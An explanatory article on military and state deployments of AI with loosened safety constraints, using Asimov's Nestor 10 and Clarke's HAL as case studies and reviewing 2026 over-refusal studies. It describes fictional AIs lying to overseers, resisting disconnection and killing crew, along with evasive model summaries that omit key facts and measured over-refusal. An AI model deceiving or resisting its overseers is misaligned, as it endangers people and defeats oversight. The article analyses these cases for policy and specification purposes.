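# AI systems with reduced safety constraints in state and military use

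## What it means to reduce an AI system's safety constraints

A safety constraint is anything that stops an AI system from causing harm or stops people from using it to cause harm. It may be a written rule of use, a filter that blocks certain answers, or a tendency to refuse that the system learned in training. The public versions of ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Grok (xAI) have all three. These are large language models, which are programs that read and write text. Some governments and armed forces want versions that refuse less, have fewer filters or come without the company's rules, and companies have supplied them. A reduced-constraint deployment is the use of such a version. The best-documented examples are American, and most belong to the Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

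A company can reduce an AI system's safety constraints in very different ways. For example, it can change its usage rules to let an intelligence agency analyse foreign messages, or it can retrain the model itself to stop declining questions about weapons.

### Four layers, and one request that passes through them

Four things can constrain an AI system: the law, the usage policy and contract of the supplier (the company that develops the model and provides it to the state), the filters and monitoring around the model, and the model's own trained behaviour.

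Suppose a military intelligence analyst has the transcript of an intercepted phone call in which two men seem to be planning an attack on a barracks. She gives it to a language model and asks for a five-line summary for her commander. US analysts have used language models for similar work, feeding them satellite images and drone footage to identify targets and draft summaries for the chain of command, according to the BBC's sources, cited in Ubiratã Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*.

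The law applies before she types anything. Someone needed authority to intercept the call, and her service needs authority to keep the transcript and use it. Legislatures and courts control this layer, and in the United States the president also issues directions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, prohibits using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for compliance. But a statute can't block the analyst's request by itself, so the law stops her only if she, a colleague or a lawyer knows the rule and acts on it. Some of the official rules that apply to her are also much easier to lift than a statute. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the Department's AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal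 Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI.

The next constraint is the supplier's usage policy, its written rules on what customers may do with the system, together with the contract that applies or amends those rules for one customer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans tracking people through their communications without their consent, even by analysing data that someone collected earlier, and lists battlefield management as an example. An analyst who pasted her transcript into an ordinary commercial account would very probably break the policy. However, Anthropic can agree other terms with governments, and has done so since at least June 2024. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* described exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, including advance warning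 of military activities. The analyst's work is close to this, and such a contract would allow her request. An "any lawful use" clause would also allow it, because it lets the government use the system for every purpose the law permits, whatever the usage policy says.

Suppliers enforce the rules in their contracts with software around the model. Filters check requests or answers and block some of them, and monitoring lets staff look for abuse. Anthropic uses both, and may warn a customer or throttle, suspend or close the account. The transcript could easily trip a filter. If the two men discuss quantities of explosive, software that searches for bomb-making will detect it, and may be unable to tell a reader who wants to prevent the bombing from one who wants to carry it out.

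Who controls the filters depends on where the model runs. The supplier controls them when it runs on the public internet. But the Pentagon's SIPRNet (for classified information) and JWICS (for top-secret material) have no connection to outside networks, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. A supplier's safety staff would not see requests made there from their own offices. Either the government runs the filters and reads the logs, it gives the supplier access, or nobody monitors the system. On 27 October 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, ordered a study of commercial AI on classified networks. The study's many questions include how vendors could get access to customer data there, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

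A transcript that passes the filters reaches the model, which may still refuse to summarise it. During training, the supplier rewards some responses and discourages others, which gives the model a tendency to refuse certain requests even when no filter or contract is involved. A text that contains secrecy markings and describes killing is likely to trigger a refusal. If the model refuses openly, the analyst loses a few minutes and writes the summary herself. An evasive answer is worse, because the commander may receive five fluent lines that omit the target and the date, with no sign that anything is missing. Only someone who can train the model controls this layer. This is usually the supplier, though a government that holds its own copy of a model may be able to change its behaviour by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples.

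Changing the constraints at one layer leaves the other layers unchanged. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes a military product that supports "all lawful uses" but has safeguards "at the model and platform level". A government can therefore secure a contract that allows every lawful use and still find that the model will not summarise the phone call. Anthropic, by contrast, trained models for national security customers to refuse less, but insisted on contractual limits against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Department responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that its products endanger national security, and that Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

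### Removing, narrowing and replacing a constraint

Removing a constraint means taking it away without replacing it. The most direct demand for removal is in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) sent to its senior leaders on 9 January. In a passage that R Street Institute's *Tech leader* reproduces, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into all the Department's contracts for AI services. Where that happens, the usage policy no longer applies as a separate layer, and only the law, the filters or the model can prevent the uses it used to block.

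Narrowing a constraint keeps the rule but applies it to fewer cases. Under *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), Anthropic may allow carefully selected government bodies to use its models for foreign intelligence analysis, while keeping its bans on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. An analyst might therefore be allowed to use a model to analyze a call between two foreigners abroad, but not for domestic surveillance. Before agreeing to an exception, Anthropic considers the agency's legal powers, the safeguards against misuse and mistakes, independent and democratic oversight of the agency, and the agency's willingness to keep talking to the company. As of March 2026, the exception applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a low level on Anthropic's scale of dangerous capability.

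Replacement swaps one constraint for another, often at a different layer. For example, security researchers can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for access with adjusted filters, so checking the person partly replaces checking the words. A good replacement can leave a system about as safe as it was, which removal can do only if the constraint achieved nothing useful.

Real deals mix these. When OpenAI joined the Department's unclassified AI portal in February 2026, it and the Department lifted many of the usual restrictions but kept some safeguards, according to Reuters reporting in The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*. In July OpenAI listed three uses that its contracts with the Department bar: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, as Broadband Breakfast's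 *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. An outsider cannot tell from that list alone whether the three bans replaced older rules or are what remained of them.

### Why governments ask

Military and intelligence staff routinely write about weapons, killing, surveillance and secrets, subjects on which suppliers train public models to be careful. Refusals that protect the public from a few dangerous customers can make the same model useless to an analyst whose job is to read about attacks.

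Military officials also object on principle to rules added by companies. They consider such rules unnecessary and believe they should be free to use commercial AI as they see fit within US law, according to The Decoder. Defense One (2026) interpreted the January strategy similarly, as requiring a use of AI to meet only the legal standard that the Department applies to force in general. But even in a lawful use, such as summarizing an intercepted call, a language model can hallucinate, meaning that it produces false statements in fluent prose. AI researchers warn that such errors could kill people in sensitive military settings.

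The presidential memorandum of June 2026 reflects a different worry, about control. It directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system on which the forces depend, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This conflicts with a usage policy under which the supplier may suspend any customer it suspects of a violation. A commander does not want a company to decide in the middle of an operation that he has broken its terms. Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had made a mistake in relying on one model, regardless of who was right in the dispute with Anthropic, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

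These arguments support different changes. If refusals hinder the analyst, the supplier can retrain the model on the kind of material she works with and leave the usage policy alone. If the worry is a sudden cut-off, a contract can rule one out, and the model does not need to refuse less. Dropping the supplier's rules altogether is justified only if the law is enough by itself, which is much harder to establish.

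### What secrecy adds

Public models get a rough form of testing because millions of people use them, researchers probe them, and newspapers report their failures. A model on a closed network gets none of this. Only people with clearance can try it, they may not be free to discuss what they find, and few of them will know what the supplier changed.

The contracts and policies are not much easier to see. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages about the Department's AI contracts, many of them heavily redacted, which Biddle's outlet, The Intercept, obtained only by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Just one contract in the set, OpenAI's, covered deployment on a classified network. A companion article discussed the Pentagon's request to OpenAI for AI that would rarely refuse. The June memorandum provides for a classified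 annex, so part of the governing policy is also secret. In July, the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) criticised how little the Department tells lawmakers and the public about its use of these tools. A change in trained behaviour need not appear in any contract, which makes it the hardest kind of change to detect from outside.

### Government AI products since 2025

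In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models solely for US national security customers. Agencies were already using the models, in top-secret settings according to a source cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*. Anthropic said the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", but did not say how much less or which refusals it kept. It also claimed that they better understand intelligence and defence documents, languages and dialects important to national security, and cybersecurity data, but these are improvements in ability rather than reductions in safety constraints. Anthropic said the models went through the same safety testing as every other Claude model. The announcement contained no results, and only people in classified environments have access to the models, so outsiders cannot verify this.

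On 14 July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and Biddle traces the tools now on the Department's classified networks back to them.

GenAI.mil, a portal that gives the Department's roughly three million staff access to commercial models, opened on 9 December 2025. Google's Gemini was the first model on it (Department of War, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). The portal is cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's security grade for sensitive but unclassified data. xAI signed an agreement to join soon after the launch, and OpenAI announced its own in February 2026. The dispute over contract terms kept Claude off the portal.

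On 1 May 2026, eight companies agreed to deploy their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The companies were SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) defines Level 6 as being for information up to secret and Level 7 as being for highly restricted data.

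ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government became available on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026. The Department of War's release on ChatGPT Mil presented it as a tool for unclassified paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and its release on Grok gave market research and supply chains as examples. Neither release mentioned refusals or filters. In ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, OpenAI's head of government sales mentioned "clear safeguards" but didn't describe any. Within a month, the portal had more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

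Some of the problems that annoy those users are unrelated to safety constraints. One official told Vincent that they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as access to an inbox, which a model that refused less would not have fixed.

Michael said in September that about 90 per cent of the Department's classified work had moved from Claude to other models, and that staff on Maven, the military's intelligence and targeting platform, were using ChatGPT and Grok. In October the Pentagon announced the end of its use of Anthropic's tools. In November it renamed the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, after the president ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Programmes and contracts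 carry on as before, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, and more models are due on GenAI.mil.

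## Stating exactly which constraint is removed: two cases from fiction

Anyone who wants to remove a safety constraint should first write down exactly what they are removing and what else depends on it. This step is easy to skip when the reason for the change is good and the change looks small. Officials skip it in two well-known works of science fiction. In one, a military station commissions robots with half a sentence missing from their most important rule. In the other, a government orders an honest computer to keep a secret. Both cases are easier to study than real deployments because the reader can see the rule, the change and the consequences together.

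### Half a sentence in "Little Lost Robot"

Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) includes "Little Lost Robot", a story he first published in 1947. Asimov's robots obey three laws, which their manufacturer builds into their brains. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.

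Asimov first stated all three laws in *Runaround* (1942), a story that already involves an altered constraint. A robot on Mercury has an unusually strong Third Law. When its owners send it to fetch selenium from a dangerous place, its obedience to the order balances its self-protection, and it runs in circles. Robohub recounts that they get it back by putting their own lives at risk, because the First Law outranks the other two.

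"Little Lost Robot" takes place at Hyper Base, a research station among the asteroids where Major-General Kallner is in charge of developing an interstellar engine. His technicians sometimes have to stand in a weak field of gamma radiation. Short exposures don't harm people, but gamma rays destroy robots' brains. Whenever a man stepped into a field, the nearest robot ran in to drag him out. The robot succeeded if the field was very weak, and work stopped until the staff had cleared all the robots away. In a slightly stronger field it collapsed before reaching him, and the base lost an expensive machine.

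The staff told the robots that a man could safely stay in the field for half an hour, and the robots replied that he might forget and stay for an hour. The staff then ordered them to keep out, but this failed because orders fall under the Second Law, which ranks below the First. Warning the robots about the danger to themselves also failed, because self-preservation ranks last. Kallner had some reason to think the rescues unnecessary, as the base had had only two radiation accidents, neither fatal.

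So the government asked the manufacturer, US Robots, for a few robots whose First Law was only that no robot may harm a human being. Kallner insists that this modified the law and did not remove it. He has a point, and a supplier today might call it narrowing. But the change removed the clause about inaction for every danger a person could be in, although the general had complained about only one danger.

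The change was also secret. The public tolerated robots only because the government could promise that every robot had an unbreakable First Law. US Robots left the serial numbers off all robots of this model, the NS-2, and delivered the modified ones mixed in with normal ones. It also built in an instruction never to reveal the modification to unauthorised people. The government promised to take only twelve, to use them only at the base and to destroy them when the engine was finished. It offered the company a fortune and threatened anti-robot legislation if the company refused. Nobody told Susan Calvin, the company's chief robopsychologist, whose job was to understand how its robots would behave.

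### The falling weight

When Calvin does find out, her colleague Peter Bogert, a mathematician, tells her that the modified robots are essentially harmless. He challenges her to name one way in which such a robot could hurt anybody. She imagines a robot holding a heavy weight above a person. Set out in steps, her argument is this:

1. The modified law forbids the robot to harm a human being. It does not require the robot to prevent harm.
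2. The robot is strong and quick enough to drop the weight and snatch it away before it lands. It knows this, so it can let go without expecting to hurt anyone. The law permits the drop.
3. Once the weight has left the robot's hand, gravity is moving it. The robot is no longer doing anything to the person.
4. The robot can now change its mind and leave the weight alone. That is inaction, and the law permits inaction.
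5. The weight kills the person, and the robot has not broken the law at any point.

The full First Law forbids step 4, and it also made step 2 safe. Dropping the weight was harmless only if the robot was certain to catch it, and the clause about inaction made that certain. The half of the law that Kallner kept depended on the half he cut, and nobody could have learned this by reading the remaining half alone.

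Someone defending the modification could correctly say that a robot that lets go *intending* to kill has harmed a person by an act, which the modified law still forbids. This is why the robot in Calvin's example changes its mind after it lets go. The danger depends on how the robot judges the drop beforehand. If it asks whether it *will* catch the weight, it can sincerely answer yes and then change its mind, but if it asks only whether it *could*, it can plan the killing from the start. Bogert calls her example "an awful stretch of imagination". He may be right that it is unlikely, but it still answers his request for one way a modified robot could do harm.

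Kallner needed a much narrower change than the one he got. His problem involved only radiation, and only exposures that his own safety rules allowed. An exception for people who were in a radiation field within the permitted time would have let the technicians work, while still requiring a robot to catch a falling weight. Asimov does not say whether US Robots could have built a robot with such an exception. The drawback is that a robot would still have run in after anyone who overstayed, and in a stronger field the base would have lost the robot.

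The base could instead have kept the duty to rescue people from dangers that the robot itself had created. This would have dealt with the falling weight, but not with Kallner's original problem. The robot that later goes missing worked on the base's field generators, and a robot that had switched on a field would still have had to run into it to rescue people. This repair sounds as good as the other, and it takes a list of actual cases to find the flaw.

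Robots can also cause a death through a series of permitted steps, even when no clause is missing. Roger Clarke's *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), an information technology consultant's analysis of the stories, describes a case from one of Asimov's novels. A man tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and tells another to serve the milk. The drinker dies, though neither robot knowingly harmed anyone. A user of a language model can divide up a task in the same way, so whoever approves a change to the model's constraints should look at sequences of requests as well as single ones.

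### Sixty-three identical robots

The crisis at Hyper Base begins when Gerald Black, a young physicist who is behind with his work, loses his temper, swears at a modified robot called Nestor 10 and tells it to go and lose itself. He only wants it to go away, but the robot takes him literally and hides on a cargo ship carrying 62 normal NS-2s. The staff now count 63 robots, and all 63 deny ever having worked at the base.

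One of the robots is lying to people who are entitled to question it, which alarms Calvin. Bogert thinks it is obeying an order. The person with the most authority over the robot gave that order as urgently as possible, and nobody can now give a stronger one.

Without serial numbers, the investigators have to identify the robot by what it does. This is difficult because the modification removed only a compulsion, so the robot can still do whatever a normal one does. Calvin spends five hours interviewing all 63 robots and Bogert analyses the recordings, but they find nothing.

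Next they drop a weight towards a seated man and knock it aside at the last moment with a beam of force. A normal robot has to rush forward to help. Nestor 10 is free to stay where it is, but it rushes forward with the others, ten times out of ten.

Calvin then puts electric cables between the robots and the man and tells the robots that touching the cables will kill them. She expects the normal robots to come anyway and Nestor 10 to stay in its seat, but all 63 stay. The night before, one robot had pointed out to the others that a robot that dies on the way saves nobody, then or later. Calvin concludes that this robot was Nestor 10. If she is right, a single altered robot has changed how 62 unaltered ones behave.

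She finally catches it through a difference in training, unrelated to the First Law. To avoid suspicion, US Robots had not taught any NS-2 the physics used at the base, so the modified robots learned it after they arrived. A normal NS-2 can detect radiation but cannot tell what kind it is. Calvin keeps the robots apart, tells each of them that deadly gamma rays will lie between it and the person in danger, and takes the chair herself, but she actually uses harmless infrared. The normal robots stay put. Nestor 10 recognises the infrared and starts forward, as it expects all the others to do, and remembers too late that they can't tell infrared from gamma rays. It then tries to attack her, and Black destroys it with real gamma rays.

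The search stops work on the engine, and the whole affair lasts two weeks. Calvin twice proposes destroying all 63 robots, worth about two million dollars, because she can't find the dangerous one. A private list of serial numbers would have identified it at once, but the officials kept no such list because they wanted to hide the modified robots from the public. The robot is found only because of a gap in the robots' education, which nobody had planned as a means of identification. Afterwards Kallner agrees to destroy the remaining modified robots and says the base will manage with normal ones or, if necessary, with none, an option the base had rejected when it chose to change the First Law.

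### HAL and the order to conceal

In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001*, a computer called HAL 9000 runs the spaceship Discovery. Two astronauts, David Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three scientists are in hibernation. HAL and the scientists know that the purpose of the voyage is to follow up a signal sent by an alien object buried on the Moon, but Bowman and Poole do not. The planners kept it from the two men because they would be on television throughout the first weeks of the flight, and a secret that big would show in their voices and manner.

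In Clarke's sequel, *2010*, a secret memo by Heywood Floyd, who had helped run the mission, gives the official explanation of what went wrong. Planning for the voyage was already well advanced when the object was found, and the president's order to keep it secret was added to an existing design. HAL had to be able to finish the mission alone if the crew died or were incapacitated, so officials gave it all the facts while forbidding it to share them with Bowman or Poole. But its designers had built it to process information "without distortion or concealment". Floyd had objected at the time, and his superiors overruled him.

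In the first novel, HAL begins to make mistakes under the strain. It turns against the radio link that controllers on Earth use to monitor its performance, and reports a fault in a working antenna unit. After a threat to disconnect it, HAL kills Poole. When Bowman starts to wake the scientists, HAL opens the airlocks, killing them. Bowman reaches an emergency shelter, puts on a spacesuit and shuts down the higher parts of HAL's brain.

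Hyper Base removed too much of a rule. HAL's superiors gave an order that required an exception to HAL's honesty, but they didn't change HAL to allow one. The same mismatch between layers leaves a government with a permissive contract and a model that still refuses.

HAL had three relevant instructions, each given for a sensible reason. It had to give the crew accurate information, keep the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole, and complete the mission alone if the crew could not. The first two conflict as long as someone HAL must deceive is awake, and the third lets the mission continue with no one awake. If the whole crew is dead, HAL can comply with all three. Floyd supposes that HAL saw killing the crew as the only way to resolve the conflict, though he admits this is a guess. His memo mentions no rule that put the crew's lives above the mission.

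The damage also spread beyond the one subject the officials wanted kept secret. The direct lie that Floyd describes was about an antenna, and a crew in deep space depends on its computer to report faults truthfully. The officials could have told HAL to say openly that some facts were restricted, which would have protected those facts while admitting that a secret existed. Even that might have failed, because in the first novel concealment alone is enough to trouble HAL.

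The two novels give slightly different causes for HAL's breakdown. In *2001*, HAL might have coped with the conflict if nobody had threatened to disconnect it, which it equates with death. In *2010*, the conflict alone seems to be enough. Bowman hears a theory from Earth that HAL felt unconscious guilt, and the best evidence for it is that another 9000 computer, at Mission Control, developed the same psychosis. The planners might therefore have found the problem before launch by giving a computer on the ground the same orders.

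The films differ more. Stanley Kubrick made the 1968 film deliberately ambiguous and was very reluctant to explain it, according to Centauri Dreams' *The People's Space Odyssey* (2020). Someone who has seen only that film could reasonably think HAL simply went wrong. The 1984 film of *2010* attributes HAL's behavior to contradictory orders from the White House's National Security Council. An online history of computers in film quotes HAL's creator in its entry on *2001*: "HAL was told to lie by people who find it easy to lie."

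### A specification checklist

Both disasters suggest the same five entries for a written specification.

| What to write down | Hyper Base | Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| The clause removed or suspended, in its exact words | "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm" | Accurate reporting, suspended for two people on one subject, with HAL's design unchanged |
| The reason | Robots interrupted work and destroyed themselves in fields that people could tolerate | Bowman and Poole might give the secret away on television |
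| Other cases the clause covered | Every other danger to a person, including dangers the robot starts itself | Reports of faults, on which the crew's lives depended |
| Who knows | Senior officials and some of the base's staff, but not the company's robopsychologist | Officials, HAL and three sleeping scientists, but not the two men awake |
| How to identify an altered unit | No serial numbers, only an accidental difference in training | Nothing on board showed the two astronauts that HAL had special orders |

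The third entry takes the most work. The people asking for a change know which clause is in their way and why, but they often don't know what else that clause does. Someone who understands the original design has to fill in that entry. At US Robots, that person would have been Calvin.

The fourth matters even when everybody means well. Roger Clarke describes another Asimov story, "The Machine That Won the War", in which a computer receives poor data during a war. Each of the managers responsible hides the problem from the others and secretly adjusts the data or the settings by intuition. The director doesn't know about the adjustments, but luckily he has never relied much on the computer.

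The checklist can be applied to the military analyst who wants a language model to summarise an intercepted phone call about an attack. The first entry could say that the model no longer treats a description of planned violence as a reason to decline to summarise a transcript. This is better than "fewer refusals on classified material", which is close to how Anthropic publicly described its Claude Gov models. The reason for the change is that evasive summaries can leave out the target and the date. Another case to check is a user who invents a transcript of two men planning an attack and asks the model to fill in the missing details. The new wording covers only summaries, so the model should still refuse him, and somebody should test that it does.

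The people who know should include the commander who reads the summaries. To identify the model, the system can label every answer with the model version that produced it. The supplier can also record a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if the files do. A label or hash like this would have made Nestor 10 easy to find. But a hash shows only that two models differ, so the other four entries are needed to describe how.

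An "any lawful use" clause needs a much longer list because someone has to fill in the third entry separately for each rule in the supplier's usage policy.

### What a story can prove

Engineers have long taken Asimov's robots seriously. Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958, traced his fascination with robots to reading *I, Robot*. *Ethics of Killer Robots* (2007) records that Philip Argy, the president of the Australian Computer Society, quoted the First Law that year in a newspaper article about new Korean guard robots that could fire on people autonomously.

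Roger Clarke makes the most thorough use of the stories, treating them as a thought experiment to work out what a design would lead to. He discusses Hyper Base under the heading of audit, which covers how anyone could prevent, detect and deal with changes to a particular robot's laws. He takes the falling weight as proof that putting only part of a rule into a machine is risky. He adds that nobody can devise effective compliance tests for complex military systems that must work in hostile surroundings.

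He then tries to fix the laws by adding more, including one that forbids a robot to act unless its actions are subject to the laws. The longer set still has gaps, and he concludes that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. The stories don't support so general a conclusion, because they show only that Asimov's rules fail in particular ways, not whether better rules would fail too. Other academics have cited the second part of Clarke's article 78 times. A later collection on machine ethics reprinted *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* immediately before a chapter on why the Three Laws are an unacceptable basis for the subject.

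The comparison with the Three Laws fits usage policies and contracts much better than it fits trained behaviour. Policies and contracts consist of sentences, and people delete clauses from them just as Kallner did. A language model's trained tendency to refuse has no clauses to delete. In *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, the science fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer (1991) denied that the laws guide AI research. Roger Clarke wrote that most of a machine's values would be implicit, with their effects scattered across the system, so that nobody could take one out and replace it. For trained behaviour, then, the first entry on the checklist has to describe requests that the model used to refuse and now answers.

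Asimov's laws are an even worse match for military law, which permits some killing and forbids the rest. The First Law would rule out the Korean guard robots and, as Roger Clarke points out, does not deal with a single terrorist who threatens many lives. The laws are not a suitable source of rules for military systems, but Asimov's story is useful for checking what happens when someone deletes part of any rule.

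For that purpose it doesn't matter that the robots are imaginary. Anyone can check each step of the falling-weight argument against the wording of the law, and a single counterexample refutes a claim that a rule prevents some kind of harm. But Calvin also argues that robots resent obeying their inferiors and that a weakened First Law lets the resentment out. This psychology is invented, as is HAL's guilt, and a reader can find either convincing without learning anything about real machines.

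A story also cannot show how often a gap matters. Asimov said the laws were just ambiguous enough to supply the conflicts he needed for new plots, and a modification that worked without trouble for twenty years would not have given him one. Even at Hyper Base, the modified robots had worked for nine months without hurting anyone, and Nestor 10 never drops a weight on anybody. Bogert calculated that a breakdown was very unlikely and could happen only in extreme circumstances, though he refused to let Calvin see the analysis. The philosopher Daniel Dennett could use HAL to ask who is to blame when a computer kills because that question needs only a clear set of facts, but estimating risk requires measurements. Researchers have begun to make them by loosening constraints in real models and recording what else changes.

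## Establishing whether refusals obstruct legitimate work

Anyone who wants a language model to refuse less should have to show that its refusals obstruct legitimate work, as the general at Hyper Base could show that his robots were interrupting work there. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's restrictions stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. But a few examples don't establish how often this happens, or whether the model should have done what the users asked.

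Two studies from 2026 measured how often models refuse military questions. The highest refusal rate for any model was 98.2 per cent in one study and 1.7 per cent in the other. Both figures can be right, because the researchers asked very different questions.

### How to count refusals

Over-refusal is when a model declines a harmless request because it looks like a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill a python process", which only means stopping a program. To measure over-refusal, researchers send a model requests it ought to answer, sort the responses, and calculate the refusal rate, which is the share of requests refused.

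A model can fail to answer a legitimate question in several ways, and the right fix depends on how it fails. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four outcomes. If a soldier asks how to recognise a certain kind of roadside bomb, the model may say that it can't help (refusal), write about staying calm and calling a specialist (deflection), or say that it has no information about the device (lack of information). A filter may also block the answer, so that the soldier sees nothing (an invalid response). A model that lacks information about the device needs better information, which loosening its constraints won't supply. A blank response probably comes from a filter, which is easier to change than the model itself.

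Researchers disagree about whether to count deflections as refusals. The human judges in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) were told to count a response as a refusal if it looked helpful but withheld the core of what the user wanted. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) also combines direct and indirect refusals. FitzGerald and colleagues report them separately. The choice makes a large difference for an evasive model such as MiniMax M2, which refused 69.7 per cent of their main set of questions outright and deflected another 21.3 per cent. Its refusal rate is about 70 per cent if deflections are excluded and 91 per cent if they are included.

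People can sort refusals from other responses, but they are slow and need clearance to read classified material. A computer can search for phrases such as "I can't" much faster. This works well on older models: *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72 per cent of GPT-4o's 144 bare refusals were identical. Newer models give reasons and vary their wording, so a phrase search is likely to miss more of their refusals.

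The third option is to use another language model as a judge, but the judge has safety constraints too. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, filters blocked five of the judgments the researchers requested from Claude Opus 4.8. When FitzGerald and colleagues tried using only a judge model, it marked many full answers as refusals, apparently because the violent content triggered its safety training. So they searched for refusal phrases first and gave the judge only the responses that contained one.

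An evasive response that contains no refusal phrase never reaches the judge, so the study counts it as an answer. For example, the intelligence analyst's five fluent lines that omit the target and the date would count as a success. The study's deflection rates are therefore probably too low. Its three judge models agreed with each other at least 98.6 per cent of the time, but they were all given the same pre-selected responses, and the researchers left a proper comparison with human labels for later.

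### Questions that veterans expected models to refuse

FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds language models for the military. Their main test set contains 221 questions that US Army veterans wrote without help from AI. The principal author had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. The veterans aimed for realistic questions that soldiers would ask fairly often and that current models would probably refuse.

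The company put the questions to 31 public models and three military ones. The public models' refusal rates ranged from 25.8 per cent for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2 per cent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, with a median of about 65 per cent. GPT 5.2 refused 95.2 per cent of the questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused 33.5 per cent and returned a blank for another 12.8 per cent. Grok 4.1 Fast's refusal rate doubled from 41.6 per cent when it answered immediately to 83.3 per cent when it was set to reason first.

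EdgeRunner's 20-billion-parameter military model refused 96.7 per cent of requests, almost the same share as the OpenAI model that EdgeRunner had built it from. When the company altered its model to refuse less, the answer rate rose from 3.0 to 69.5 per cent and scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 per cent. Raising the answer rate to 93 per cent lowered those scores by 14 per cent.

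### Questions from the rulebook

For *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Virginia Tech took passages from official documents that US forces have to follow, covering the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Claude, GPT and Gemini models turned the passages into multiple-choice questions, and people checked the questions against the documents. This produced 519 questions, each with three possible answers.

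One question is about the main limit on an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the unit takes feasible precautions and the expected harm to civilians isn't excessive compared with the military advantage.

The researchers tested 21 models and counted any response other than A, B or C as a refusal. Fifteen models refused no questions. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused the most, at nine questions, or 1.7 per cent. DeepSeek R1 refused seven, Llama 3 8B and Claude 4.5 Haiku six each, Claude 3.5 Haiku three and Llama 4 17B two.

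Wrong answers were a much bigger problem than refusals. The best models averaged 95.4 per cent accuracy, and Qwen 3 Next 80B averaged 82.4 per cent. If an armed force stopped Qwen 3 Next 80B from refusing, the model would still often get the rules wrong.

### Why one figure is 98 per cent and the other under 2

| | Veterans' questions | Rulebook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | EdgeRunner AI, which sells military AI | Virginia Tech, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research and National Science Foundation |
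| Selection | Likely to provoke a refusal | Reviewed to avoid violence |
| Form of answer | Free text | A, B or C |
| Highest refusal rate | 98.2% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 94.7% | 0% |

The choice of models can't explain the gap, because some models were in both tests. GPT-5 Mini refused nearly all of the veterans' questions and none of the rulebook questions. DeepSeek R1 refused less than any other public model in the EdgeRunner study but had the second-most refusals in the Virginia Tech study.

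Most of the gap comes from how each team chose its questions. The veterans looked for questions that models would refuse, which raised their refusal rate. Johns and colleagues reviewed theirs to avoid violence, because they didn't want to measure oversensitive filters reacting to keywords, and this lowered their rate. Neither rate is therefore a good estimate of how often models refuse legitimate questions overall.

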